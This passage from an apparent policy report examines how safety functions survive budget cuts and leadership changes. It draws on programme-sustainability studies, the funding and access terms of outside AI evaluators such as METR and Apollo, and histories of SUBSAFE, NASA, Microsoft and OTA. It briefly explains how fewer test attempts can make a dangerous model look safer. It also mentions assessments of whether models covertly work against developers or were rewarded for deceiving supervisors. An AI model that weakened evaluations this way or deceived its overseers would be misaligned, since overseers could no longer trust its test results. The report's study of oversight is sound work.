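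*The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012), the largest of these reviews, covered 125 studies, 80 of which looked at programmes at least two years after they began. About two-thirds of the studies did not define what they meant by continuing. The review also found that programmes more often survived in part than as a whole. When independent observers rated the staff's work, fewer than half of the staff still carried out the practice to a high standard. But of 56 studies that tracked how much of a programme staff carried out after the initial support ended, 19 found a fall, 17 found a rise, and most of the others had mixed results.

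### Why part of a programme survives

When a grant ends, a manager can usually keep the parts of a programme that existing staff can fit into their working day and drop the parts that need an extra salary. Twelve of the studies in Scheirer's review suggested that programmes lasted longer if local staff could modify them, and five mentioned volunteers or other cheap ways of doing the work. Few of the studies checked whether the changes had removed what made the programme effective.

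Ines's test could easily go the same way. If a grant pays her two engineers and then runs out, Tomas will still have the requests and the software, so he will run the test and read the answers himself. If a researcher asks whether the company still has its water-plant test, he will say yes. But he doesn't know plant control systems, and the score was meaningful only because experts read the answers.

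Thirteen of the studies in Scheirer's review emphasised the role of a champion, someone close to the daily work who can also get senior management's attention. Champions can leave, though, and Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues found less support for their importance. Of the 66 studies in their review that looked for influences on survival, 11 pointed to champions, 13 to funding and 22 to the workforce, including having enough staff with the right skills and attitudes. Scheirer admits that her coding involved judgement, and she counted a strong executive director as a champion, which may explain some of the difference.

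*Organizational Factors Influencing Implementation of Evidence-Based Practices for Integrated Treatment* describes a mental-health agency with few resources that had built a successful partnership with university researchers. The partnership ended after the agency's leadership changed. When the researchers interviewed the staff again, the staff had come to distrust research and were using the recommended practices less.

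The evidence on whether programmes need new funding to survive is mixed. Nine of the studies in Scheirer's review stressed that new funding was important, but two of the more rigorous ones found that getting it did not predict whether a programme survived, even though the people running the programmes thought it was crucial. One possible reason is that some programmes no longer needed a grant because their host had absorbed them into its ordinary work. *A mixed-methods study of system-level sustainability of evidence-based practices* supports this explanation. It examined 12 large initiatives offering a therapy for parents and young children, and found that the therapy was more likely to last where organisations integrated it into their existing practices and monitored its quality. It also found that financing mattered.

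### Budget cuts inside AI developers

Large AI developers already pay for most of their safety work from their own budgets, as grant-funded health programmes hope to do eventually. For these developers, the shock comparable to a grant ending is a cut in staff or computing time. Such a cut can come without warning, whereas a grant has a known end date that people can plan for. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power, according to its leader, without losing an outside donor.

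After a cut in computing time, testers may keep running a test but with fewer attempts, which makes it less sensitive. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. With ten attempts, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With three, the chance falls to 27 percent. Anthropic's first policy counted a single success in ten tries as a pass. Under a rule like that, the smaller test would make the same model look much safer. The system card could truthfully list the test as before, and readers would notice the change only if they checked the number of attempts.

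Outside money matters much more to academic groups, grant programmes and independent evaluators, though sometimes for reasons other than the amount of it.

### Four funding arrangements and what became of the work

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November its staff resigned, saying that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. FTX's creditors might also claim back money that groups had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, decided to return its $1.25 million. Its evaluation team survived, probably in part because the centre had other donors, and became METR, an independent organisation, in December 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited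 applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but a small project with one funder and a payroll due that month would have had little time to apply.

The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed in April 2024 for a reason other than lost funding. It had wealthy supporters, including Open Philanthropy, but they could not make the university employ its researchers. The university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising funds and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. By the institute's own account, it closed because of "administrative headwinds". Its AI governance group had become a separate organisation, GovAI, in 2021. GovAI no longer needed the faculty's permission, so it survived the closure and is still publishing.

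The AI Safety Fund continued after losing its first administrator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund pays outside researchers to develop tests for AI models. A non-profit called the Meridian Institute ran it until the Forum took over in 2025. This kept the fund going but brought the companies closer to decisions about which researchers to fund. The projects themselves may still end, since each has to find its next grant.

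In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $30 million over three years, mainly to gain influence over its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. By the time the grant ended, OpenAI had created a profit-making arm and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so losing $10 million a year can hardly have affected its research. The safety work that Open Philanthropy had helped to start continued with company money, but the donor's influence declined as OpenAI's budget grew. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Dario Amodei and other senior safety researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

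### Where evaluators get their money and access

METR relies mainly on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It does not take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. Most of the other small evaluators are also non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The article quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that they need "a viable business model". Apollo Research also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which could give it some income that doesn't depend on donors.

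METR could replace a donor, as the groups that lost FTX money had to, but only OpenAI can let it examine an unreleased OpenAI model. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, two of its employees and a researcher from another non-profit at first had only two days to work at OpenAI's offices, and later invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A larger grant would not have given them more time with the material. Such access can also depend on individual employees, as it did on Korbak until OpenAI dismissed him.

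### The promises to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices with nearly the same access as an employee, so she can watch a model during training and question the people making decisions. By the end of November, both companies had begun doing this.

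| Evaluator | Developer | What it may examine | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can see | Under way since October with six METR staff |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow first review; Anthropic may expand it |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | Early stage |
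| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer | Pilot with six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Two assessments intended, the second only preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreement signed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Agreement signed; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

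METR has better terms at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom for now, and those in the lowest of its three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR may have gained a lot by negotiating.

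OpenAI's assessors can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. But the company must approve in advance which employees they speak to, and none can read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

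The terms that Mowshowitz quotes also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

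Mother Jones argues that an assessment on these terms is not independent. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is hardly neutral, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The restrictions seriously weaken any assessment of whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. They matter less for a narrow technical question, such as whether one training run rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors, because Apollo may be able to answer that mostly from records and experiments.

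The short terms are a bigger problem for continuity. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the pilot, they will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI could then let the arrangement lapse without breaking a contract or explaining itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the announcement came after the summer's incidents and in the same week that California sued the company over its safety record. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the unenforceable White House accord but, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's stronger September pledge. Like the early ethics reviews that companies set up under pressure from the press, the assessments will continue only if somebody still wants them after the pressure has eased.

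### Independence and a secure income

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is sensible, but evaluators can't easily meet it and have a secure income, because developers have far more money to spend on evaluation than anyone else.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. If they follow through, each would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the whole AI Safety Fund. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while the non-profits in talks about pilots would use their own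 money.

Accenture is large enough to afford losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, which gives it some independence that a small firm would lack. But since December 2025 the two companies have also run a joint business group, which a harsh report could put at risk. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the developers they assess. Their rule would exclude Accenture and protect the market for non-profit evaluators, though this does not make their argument wrong.

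METR can criticise a developer without losing a customer, but it has to keep persuading donors that its work is worth funding. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, for example, contributed to the AI Safety Fund and led Anthropic's first large investment round. Several unconnected donors would reduce both problems, because METR could refuse money from one or survive the loss of another.

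Payment by the developer would probably keep tests running more reliably, because Anthropic and OpenAI have large revenues and need evaluators for each new model. But an evaluator who fears losing the contract may keep running the tests and soften her conclusions. The practice would then survive as the breast cancer programmes did, with less of the benefit that justified it. It would be better if developers paid for evaluations but did not choose the evaluator. They could commit a fixed sum for several years to a fund, and people with no stake in the companies could decide who receives it. National banks in the United States already pay for their federal supervisor through compulsory fees, and a bank cannot switch to a more lenient examiner just because it dislikes a report.

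Even with a fund, the developer would still control evaluators' access. Evaluators therefore also need an agreed period of access, a notice period before the developer can end it, and the right to tell the public if it does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes related protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The arrangement will face a harder test when an assessor publishes a finding that delays a launch and then asks to continue for another four months.

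## Safety functions in the US Navy, NASA, Microsoft and personnel offices

Few safety practices at AI developers are ten years old, so it is too early to see how they fare over several generations of staff. Four older functions have longer records. The US Navy has certified its submarines as safe since 1963. NASA rebuilt its safety organisation after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and Microsoft made a security procedure compulsory for its programmers in 2004. American employers opened equal-opportunity offices after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, and mostly kept them when the government became less keen to enforce those laws. These offices deal with discrimination rather than safety, but their staff also had to make managers attend to a harm they could otherwise ignore.

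### The Navy after Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives its best explanation. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

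Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy apparently had no rule requiring a submarine to stay in port after such a result.

Two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with a narrow purpose: to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification before its sea trials and again before unrestricted service, and must stay certified for the rest of its life. The shipyard must produce signed records of welds, materials and tests to get the certification. Sullivan, who was in charge of the technical requirements,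 said that without such records the Navy cannot certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." The programme therefore does not rely on a founder's reputation, so it loses less when the founder retires.

In the Navy, three separate groups have to agree to a certification. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. Engineers with "technical authority" set the requirements and decide on any exceptions, so the manager who needs the submarine finished cannot grant a waiver. A safety and quality office audits everybody who does the work, including headquarters. Each group can stop the process until the others have resolved its objection. In Ines's company, by contrast, the vice-president who can waive the 3 percent threshold may also be responsible for launching the model.

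SUBSAFE also teaches newcomers why its rules exist. In compulsory annual training, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. This gives staff born after Thresher sank in 1963 some of the founders' reasons for caring about the rules.

None of this prevented a decline. In 1984, the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme. Officers can retire after 20 years' service, so most of those who had set up SUBSAFE had probably left by then, although some civilian engineers may have stayed longer. In 1985, the Navy made the safety and quality office independent, and the office's audits found faults in work that SUBSAFE was supposed to control. A group of senior experts then found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat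 the standards as goals rather than requirements. The review had started before Challenger exploded in January 1986, but the accident made it more urgent.

The submarine safety programme's manual, audits and certificates all outlasted its founders, but staff had stopped taking them seriously enough. The Navy discovered this through checks, before any certified submarine had sunk. The independent office now looks essential to the programme's design, but the Navy created it 22 years after the programme began.

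SUBSAFE's safety record is very good. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines and crew training also improved in many other ways, so SUBSAFE does not account for the whole decline. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, confirms that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years. The programme's purpose has also hardly changed. Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*, described it in almost the same words as Sullivan had a decade earlier, and according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, the 1974 manual is still in use under a new title.

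But written evidence can be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a Tacoma foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls, falsified strength test results from 1985 until a colleague noticed in 2017. More than 240 batches of steel passed on false results, and she admitted to fraud in 2021. No submarine is known to have failed as a result, but for over 30 years the shipyards and the Navy based their checks on records that looked complete. An AI developer that audits its test reports without occasionally rerunning the tests could miss false results in the same way.

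The Navy has also struggled to replace its experts. In 1998, with an ageing workforce and orders to shrink, Sullivan's command got permission to recruit young engineers while the experienced ones were still there to train them. It hired more than 1,000 people, but its net gain was only about 300 because so many others left. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which compared NASA with the Navy, suggested that NASA consider the same approach. Despite the hiring, Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was worried about having enough capable people in the near future.

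### Naval Reactors after Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, and ran it from the late 1940s until 1982, when the Navy retired him at 82 against his wishes. He personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join, and many people found it hard to imagine the programme without him.

The day after Rickover retired, President Ronald Reagan signed an order that turned Rickover's unusual position into a permanent office. It gave the director an eight-year term, responsibility for nearly everything to do with the Navy's reactors, and posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Congress later put the order into law. The result is close to what Weber called the charisma of office, because each new director gets much of the authority that Rickover had built up. Not every director has stayed for eight years, and Admiral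 John Richardson left after less than three to become head of the Navy.

The programme also preserves its knowledge well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how staff record the reason for every technical requirement. Tomas has no such record when he has to set a new threshold. The programme also regularly moves senior headquarters staff to posts in the field. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves.

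By 2003, the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* credited the programme's safety culture with 55 years of success. Bowman was the programme's director at the time and had an interest in praising it, but the Columbia investigators, who had no such interest, largely agreed with him.

The handover was easier than most because Rickover had more than 30 years to choose and train his successors. William Houston, who became director in 2024, graduated from university in 1990, eight years after Rickover left. Houston's recent predecessors had all started their careers in Rickover's time. Rickover's direct influence on the leadership therefore lasted about 40 years after he left. Ines worked on her test for only two years, so Tomas will need much more help from documents and colleagues.

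### NASA after Challenger

A faulty seal in a booster rocket destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, recommended a safety office that would report to the head of NASA, have direct authority over safety across the agency, and be independent of the programmes it checked.

That July, NASA created the office, and its new head quickly ordered studies of overtime, shortages of spare parts and problems in flight. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he lacked direct authority, and safety work around the agency still relied on other programmes for money. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended paying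 for them centrally, which NASA had still not done 13 years later.

A safety manager in that position has to request her next budget from the people whose work she checks. Even without any threat from them, if they cut every supporting activity by a tenth, she will have fewer engineers to send to their meetings and will probably be more selective about which decisions she challenges.

In 1996, NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. Tens of thousands of compulsory government inspections ended, experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over as managers. A standing panel of safety advisers reviewed the contract that year and saw no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. In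 2002, a task force proposed requiring three "keys" for every launch, one held by an independent safety group.

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit its wing. Some engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem and did not authorise the photographs. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The safety staff had said very little. NASA had told the investigators in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the investigators concluded that this did not reflect reality.

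NASA's safety organisation lasted for 17 years without getting the authority or money that the Rogers Commission wanted for it. Losing experienced people in the 1990s weakened it, but staff turnover cannot explain the lack of authority and money, which was there from the start. Attitudes that increased the danger were more durable. Over 22 years, successive managers learned to accept foam strikes because earlier shuttles had come back safely.

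The Board compared NASA with the Navy. In the shuttle programme, the same managers controlled cost, schedule, engineering and safety, and they could waive requirements more easily than their Navy counterparts. SUBSAFE was also "relatively immune to budget pressures." Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA had not used any of its accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

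The Board did not think a separate safety office was enough. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own a technical requirement are responsible for safety, so no outside office has to persuade them to care about it. They are independent because someone else is responsible for the budget and the delivery date. This distinction is relevant to whether AI developers should merge their safety teams into research. Putting safety specialists among engineers could work well, but it is risky if both then report to someone whose main task is to release the model.

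The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and confirms in a formal letter that each is ready for launch. About 2.9 percent of the launches it had verified failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The rockets may have differed in age and design, so independent checking might explain only part of the gap.

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told Congress that concern for safety would fade when the pressure of costs and deadlines returned. According to SpaceNews, he said NASA should "institutionalize a process by which these issues can be raised" rather than rely on senior managers to step in. In 2003, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center with its own funding, which can examine problems in any programme. The shuttle flew 22 more missions, all of which returned safely, before NASA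 retired it in 2011.

More recent evidence is mixed. In 2024, NASA returned Boeing's Starliner capsule from the International Space Station without its two astronauts because engineers were not sure that its thrusters would work. Administrator Bill Nelson said the two shuttle accidents had influenced the decision. But in February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the flight, and Nelson's successor, Jared Isaacman, sharply criticised the leadership and decision-making behind the flight.

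### Microsoft's procedure and its priorities

In 2001, a small team of security specialists at Microsoft advised programmers on how to make their products harder to attack. Michael Howard, a member of the team, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the work went well but there were too few specialists to meet demand. Programmers kept asking the same questions, so he and his colleague David LeBlanc answered them in a book.

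That summer and autumn, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software, and some customers began to reconsider using it. In December, Howard briefed Bill Gates, the company's chairman, for two hours and gave him a copy of the book. On 15 January 2002, Gates emailed a memo to every full-time employee. In the memo, which The Register reprinted, he wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security."

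The company then turned the priority into a procedure. It paused work on Windows to train programmers and look for flaws, and drew on that experience for the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps for designing, writing and testing software. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders authorised it and the company launched it in July 2004. A team independent of a product's developers had to carry out a final security review before the product went on sale. In its own assessment, *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004), Microsoft reported that outsiders found far fewer flaws in software that had gone through these steps.

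Trustworthy Computing, the group that looked after the procedure, lasted until 2014. In February of that year, Satya Nadella became chief executive and Gates stepped down as chairman. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that in September Microsoft cut some of the group's jobs and moved its security and privacy staff to different parts of the company. John Lambert, one of the managers, replied on Twitter that all the group's work was still there, "just under a new roof" (Redmond, 2014).

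Scott Charney, who had led the group for years, said the reorganisation was his own idea. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014), he argued that procedures built for boxed software released every three years did not suit online services that change constantly. His team would move into the division that ran those services and remain responsible for the Security Development Lifecycle across the company. OpenAI later defended the end of its Superalignment team in a similar way, but Charney could name a procedure that would continue and who would be in charge of it.

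The procedure continued, but staff changed it a good deal. Teams had complained that it was too focused on Windows, so Microsoft adapted it to other products, and later to cloud services, open-source software and AI. Microsoft still requires all its development teams to follow it, and now also applies it to AI-assisted engineering. The company's AI Red Team could build on this tradition.

### The key that Microsoft stopped changing

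In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had stolen a signing key that Microsoft used to confirm that somebody had logged in, and with it they could forge a login for almost any account on the company's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, explains why a key made in 2016 still worked seven years later.

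Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but staff still changed the consumer keys by hand. In 2021, one of these changes led to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped changing consumer keys altogether. The automatic system was not ready, and the company had no alarm for old keys. A separate programming error then let the hackers use a consumer key to get into business and government accounts.

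Staff paused a troublesome task until a better method was ready, and then nobody made sure that the method arrived. Nobody seems to have decided that old keys were safe. A pause like this can be more dangerous than openly ending a practice, because people assume it is temporary and do not look for a substitute. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations undervalue maintenance, including the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary, and that this can lead to a gradual drift towards failure.

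A State Department analyst, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, because the department paid extra for detailed records and had written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The Board found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so being a popular target did not fully explain Microsoft's problems. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo.

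Microsoft evidently kept following its security procedure for longer than it kept putting security first. The Security Development Lifecycle mainly governs how programmers build products, and it probably continued to prevent many flaws. But it could not make managers pay to replace an old login system when other work was more profitable. Gates's rule was supposed to settle such conflicts, but by 2021 it no longer reliably did.

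The Board did not mention the 2014 break-up in any of the seven reasons it gave for its conclusion. It is impossible to tell from the published evidence whether a central group would have done better. A strong one might have asked why the keys were so old, but it might have struggled too to keep up with Microsoft's cloud business, which had grown enormously since the break-up.

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. In May 2024, Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had 22 years earlier. The company linked part of its top executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. It also moved its signing keys to more secure hardware and automated their replacement.

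Of Microsoft's reforms, the automation will probably last longest, because it keeps working when managers lose interest. The pay rules last only as long as the board of directors wants them, and a memo has less effect as people join who never received it. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first repair was incomplete. This is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's own reports of progress, though it doesn't show that the reforms failed, since much of that software was old. The Cyber Safety Review Board can't check those reports, because the American government dismissed its members in January 2025.

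### Equal-opportunity offices after enforcement weakened

As Edelman pointed out, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not make clear what employers had to do. The pressure on them increased in the early 1970s, when Congress let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sue companies and the Supreme Court ruled against hiring tests that excluded black applicants and had little to do with the job.

In their 1998 article *The Strength of a Weak State*, the sociologists Frank Dobbin and John Sutton studied when 279 American companies, public agencies and non-profits had set up offices to deal with employees' rights, including departments for equal opportunity, personnel, safety and benefits. They found that the legal changes of the early 1970s had encouraged organisations to create these offices, partly because the law was vague. An employer who didn't know exactly what a judge would require could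 at least use such an office to show that it was trying to comply.

Employers generally kept these offices after the Reagan administration began weakening enforcement in 1981, even though an office that existed only to prevent lawsuits would have been an obvious target for cuts. Dobbin and Sutton argue that personnel staff had given the offices a new justification. Instead of describing them as a response to the law, staff presented them as part of "human resources management", a way to find talented people and make better use of them. They recast fair hiring rules as good business practice, and some specialists went on to promote diversity management as a competitive advantage.

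Dobbin and Sutton think this happens easily in the United States because many people there consider it improper for the government to tell companies how to run themselves. Managers prefer to believe that they adopted a practice for its efficiency, and their successors may never learn that a law prompted it. Tolbert and Zucker would call this sedimentation.

The study relied on histories that organisations reported about themselves in the mid-1980s, so it missed those that had closed by then. An office's existence is also little evidence of its results. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces over three decades to see which measures were followed by more women and black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible had the broadest effects, while diversity training and evaluating managers did little. An employer that kept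 the training but dropped the responsible manager could say that its programme had survived, but it would have kept one of the least useful parts.

A new justification can also change the work. An office that promotes fairness as profitable will find it harder to defend a measure that is fair but expensive. Ines's successors would face the same choice if a new chief executive had no interest in sabotage. Tomas could describe the water-plant test as quality control or as a way to reassure large customers, and the test would probably keep its budget. But he might then drop the requests that no customer would ask about, including some of the most dangerous.

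The business case protected the offices when the government lost interest, but it has protected them less well since the government became hostile. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told agencies to look for illegal preferences in companies' diversity programmes. Several large companies, including Meta, cut or renamed their programmes around that time. The federal ban on discrimination remained, so employers still needed somebody to handle complaints.

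### What the four have in common

The table compares the four functions.

| | Navy submarines | NASA after Challenger | Microsoft | Equal-opportunity offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Engineers who set requirements, and auditors, are separate from programme managers | Headquarters office without direct authority | Independent team reviews each product; the central group joined a business division in 2014 | Employers' own personnel staff |
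| Budget | Fairly well protected, though staff numbers fell | Mostly from the programmes under review | Company funds; some jobs lost in 2014 | Employers' funds |
| Audits | Regular, with power to stop certification | Several outside reviews with no power to make NASA act | Mostly internal; outside review after the 2023 attack | Government checks, weaker after 1981 |
| Renewal of purpose | Yearly training about Thresher | Little training about past accidents before Columbia | Gates's memo, then Nadella's 22 years later | Change from legal duty to business benefit |
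| What lasted | The procedure, and its influence after repairs in the 1980s | The office, with little influence | The procedure, but not the priority | The offices, with varied results |

Outside reviewers told NASA in 1990, 1999 and 2002 that its safety organisation was not independent, but NASA was free to ignore them. The Navy's auditors, by contrast, can stop a submarine from going to sea. AI developers' outside evaluators are currently more like NASA's reviewers, since they can publish criticism, within limits, but cannot delay a release.

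Writing down the four safety functions was not enough to keep them effective. After about 20 years, the Navy had to repair SUBSAFE and Microsoft had to restate its priority. An AI developer with a strong safety procedure today should probably plan a thorough review well before 20 years have passed, because its staff change much faster than the Navy's did.

The most obvious limit of the comparison with AI is that AI changes faster, but frequent revision need not ruin a safety practice. SUBSAFE's basic standard went through 37 changes in its first 11 years, or about one every three and a half months, which is more often than Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The bigger difference is that the dangers from AI change. Water pressure at a given depth is the same as it was in 1963, so a good test of a weld stays good, whereas OpenAI's main hacking tests lost their value in about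 seven months.

The Navy also has stronger reasons to be careful. It operates the submarines it buys, its designers and senior managers routinely join sea trials, and no competitor will take its customers if a submarine is late. David Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, but they would have to adopt such habits without most of these advantages.

Kroll and colleagues argue that these lessons apply to AI even though it is new, because accidents in many industries come from incentives, poor communication and the way the parts of a system interact, and AI companies have all of these. This is a good argument for copying the Navy's separation of duties, which does not depend on the technology, but a weaker one for copying its tests, and they themselves warn against relying on checks of individual components.

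Finally, people chose these famous cases because of how they turned out. The Columbia investigators picked SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models because they had largely avoided accidents. Other organisations may have had independent engineers, regular audits and moving training sessions, and failed anyway. Studying disasters has the opposite problem, because investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. The judgement can also depend on the date. A comparison written at the end of 1985 might well have advised the Navy to learn from NASA, because the Navy was then finding serious complacency in SUBSAFE, while NASA had flown more than 20 shuttle missions without losing an astronaut.

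## Government technology and AI safety bodies after a change of leadership

An election can replace everyone above a government safety office within a few months, including the people who wanted the office to exist. NASA and the Navy kept their safety functions through many elections, but no new president was likely to close either one. The public bodies that test AI models are far smaller, and the oldest date from 2023. The Office of Technology Assessment, a small office that advised Congress until 1995, has a longer history that includes the years after it closed.

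### A law with no money behind it

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. OTA had 110 expert researchers, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group, and counts that include other employees are higher. OTA's 1995 budget was $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*.

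Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and decided to start by cutting Congress's own staff. They gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) only enough money to close down, and it shut on 29 September 1995. They never repealed the 1972 Act that created it, so the office still exists in law. Repeal would have taken a separate bill, but the new majority could close OTA through the annual spending bill that funded it, which Congress had to pass anyway.

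*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). AI developers have made a similar case for dissolving safety teams. OTA disagreed, writing in *The OTA Legacy* that the Research Service answered legislators' questions quickly and the General Accounting Office evaluated existing programmes, while its own studies were deeper and more technical. OTA was closing and had every reason to stress these differences, but later events mostly supported it. Congress did not ask anyone to resume regular technology assessments until 2002, when it had the General Accounting Office try one on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border.

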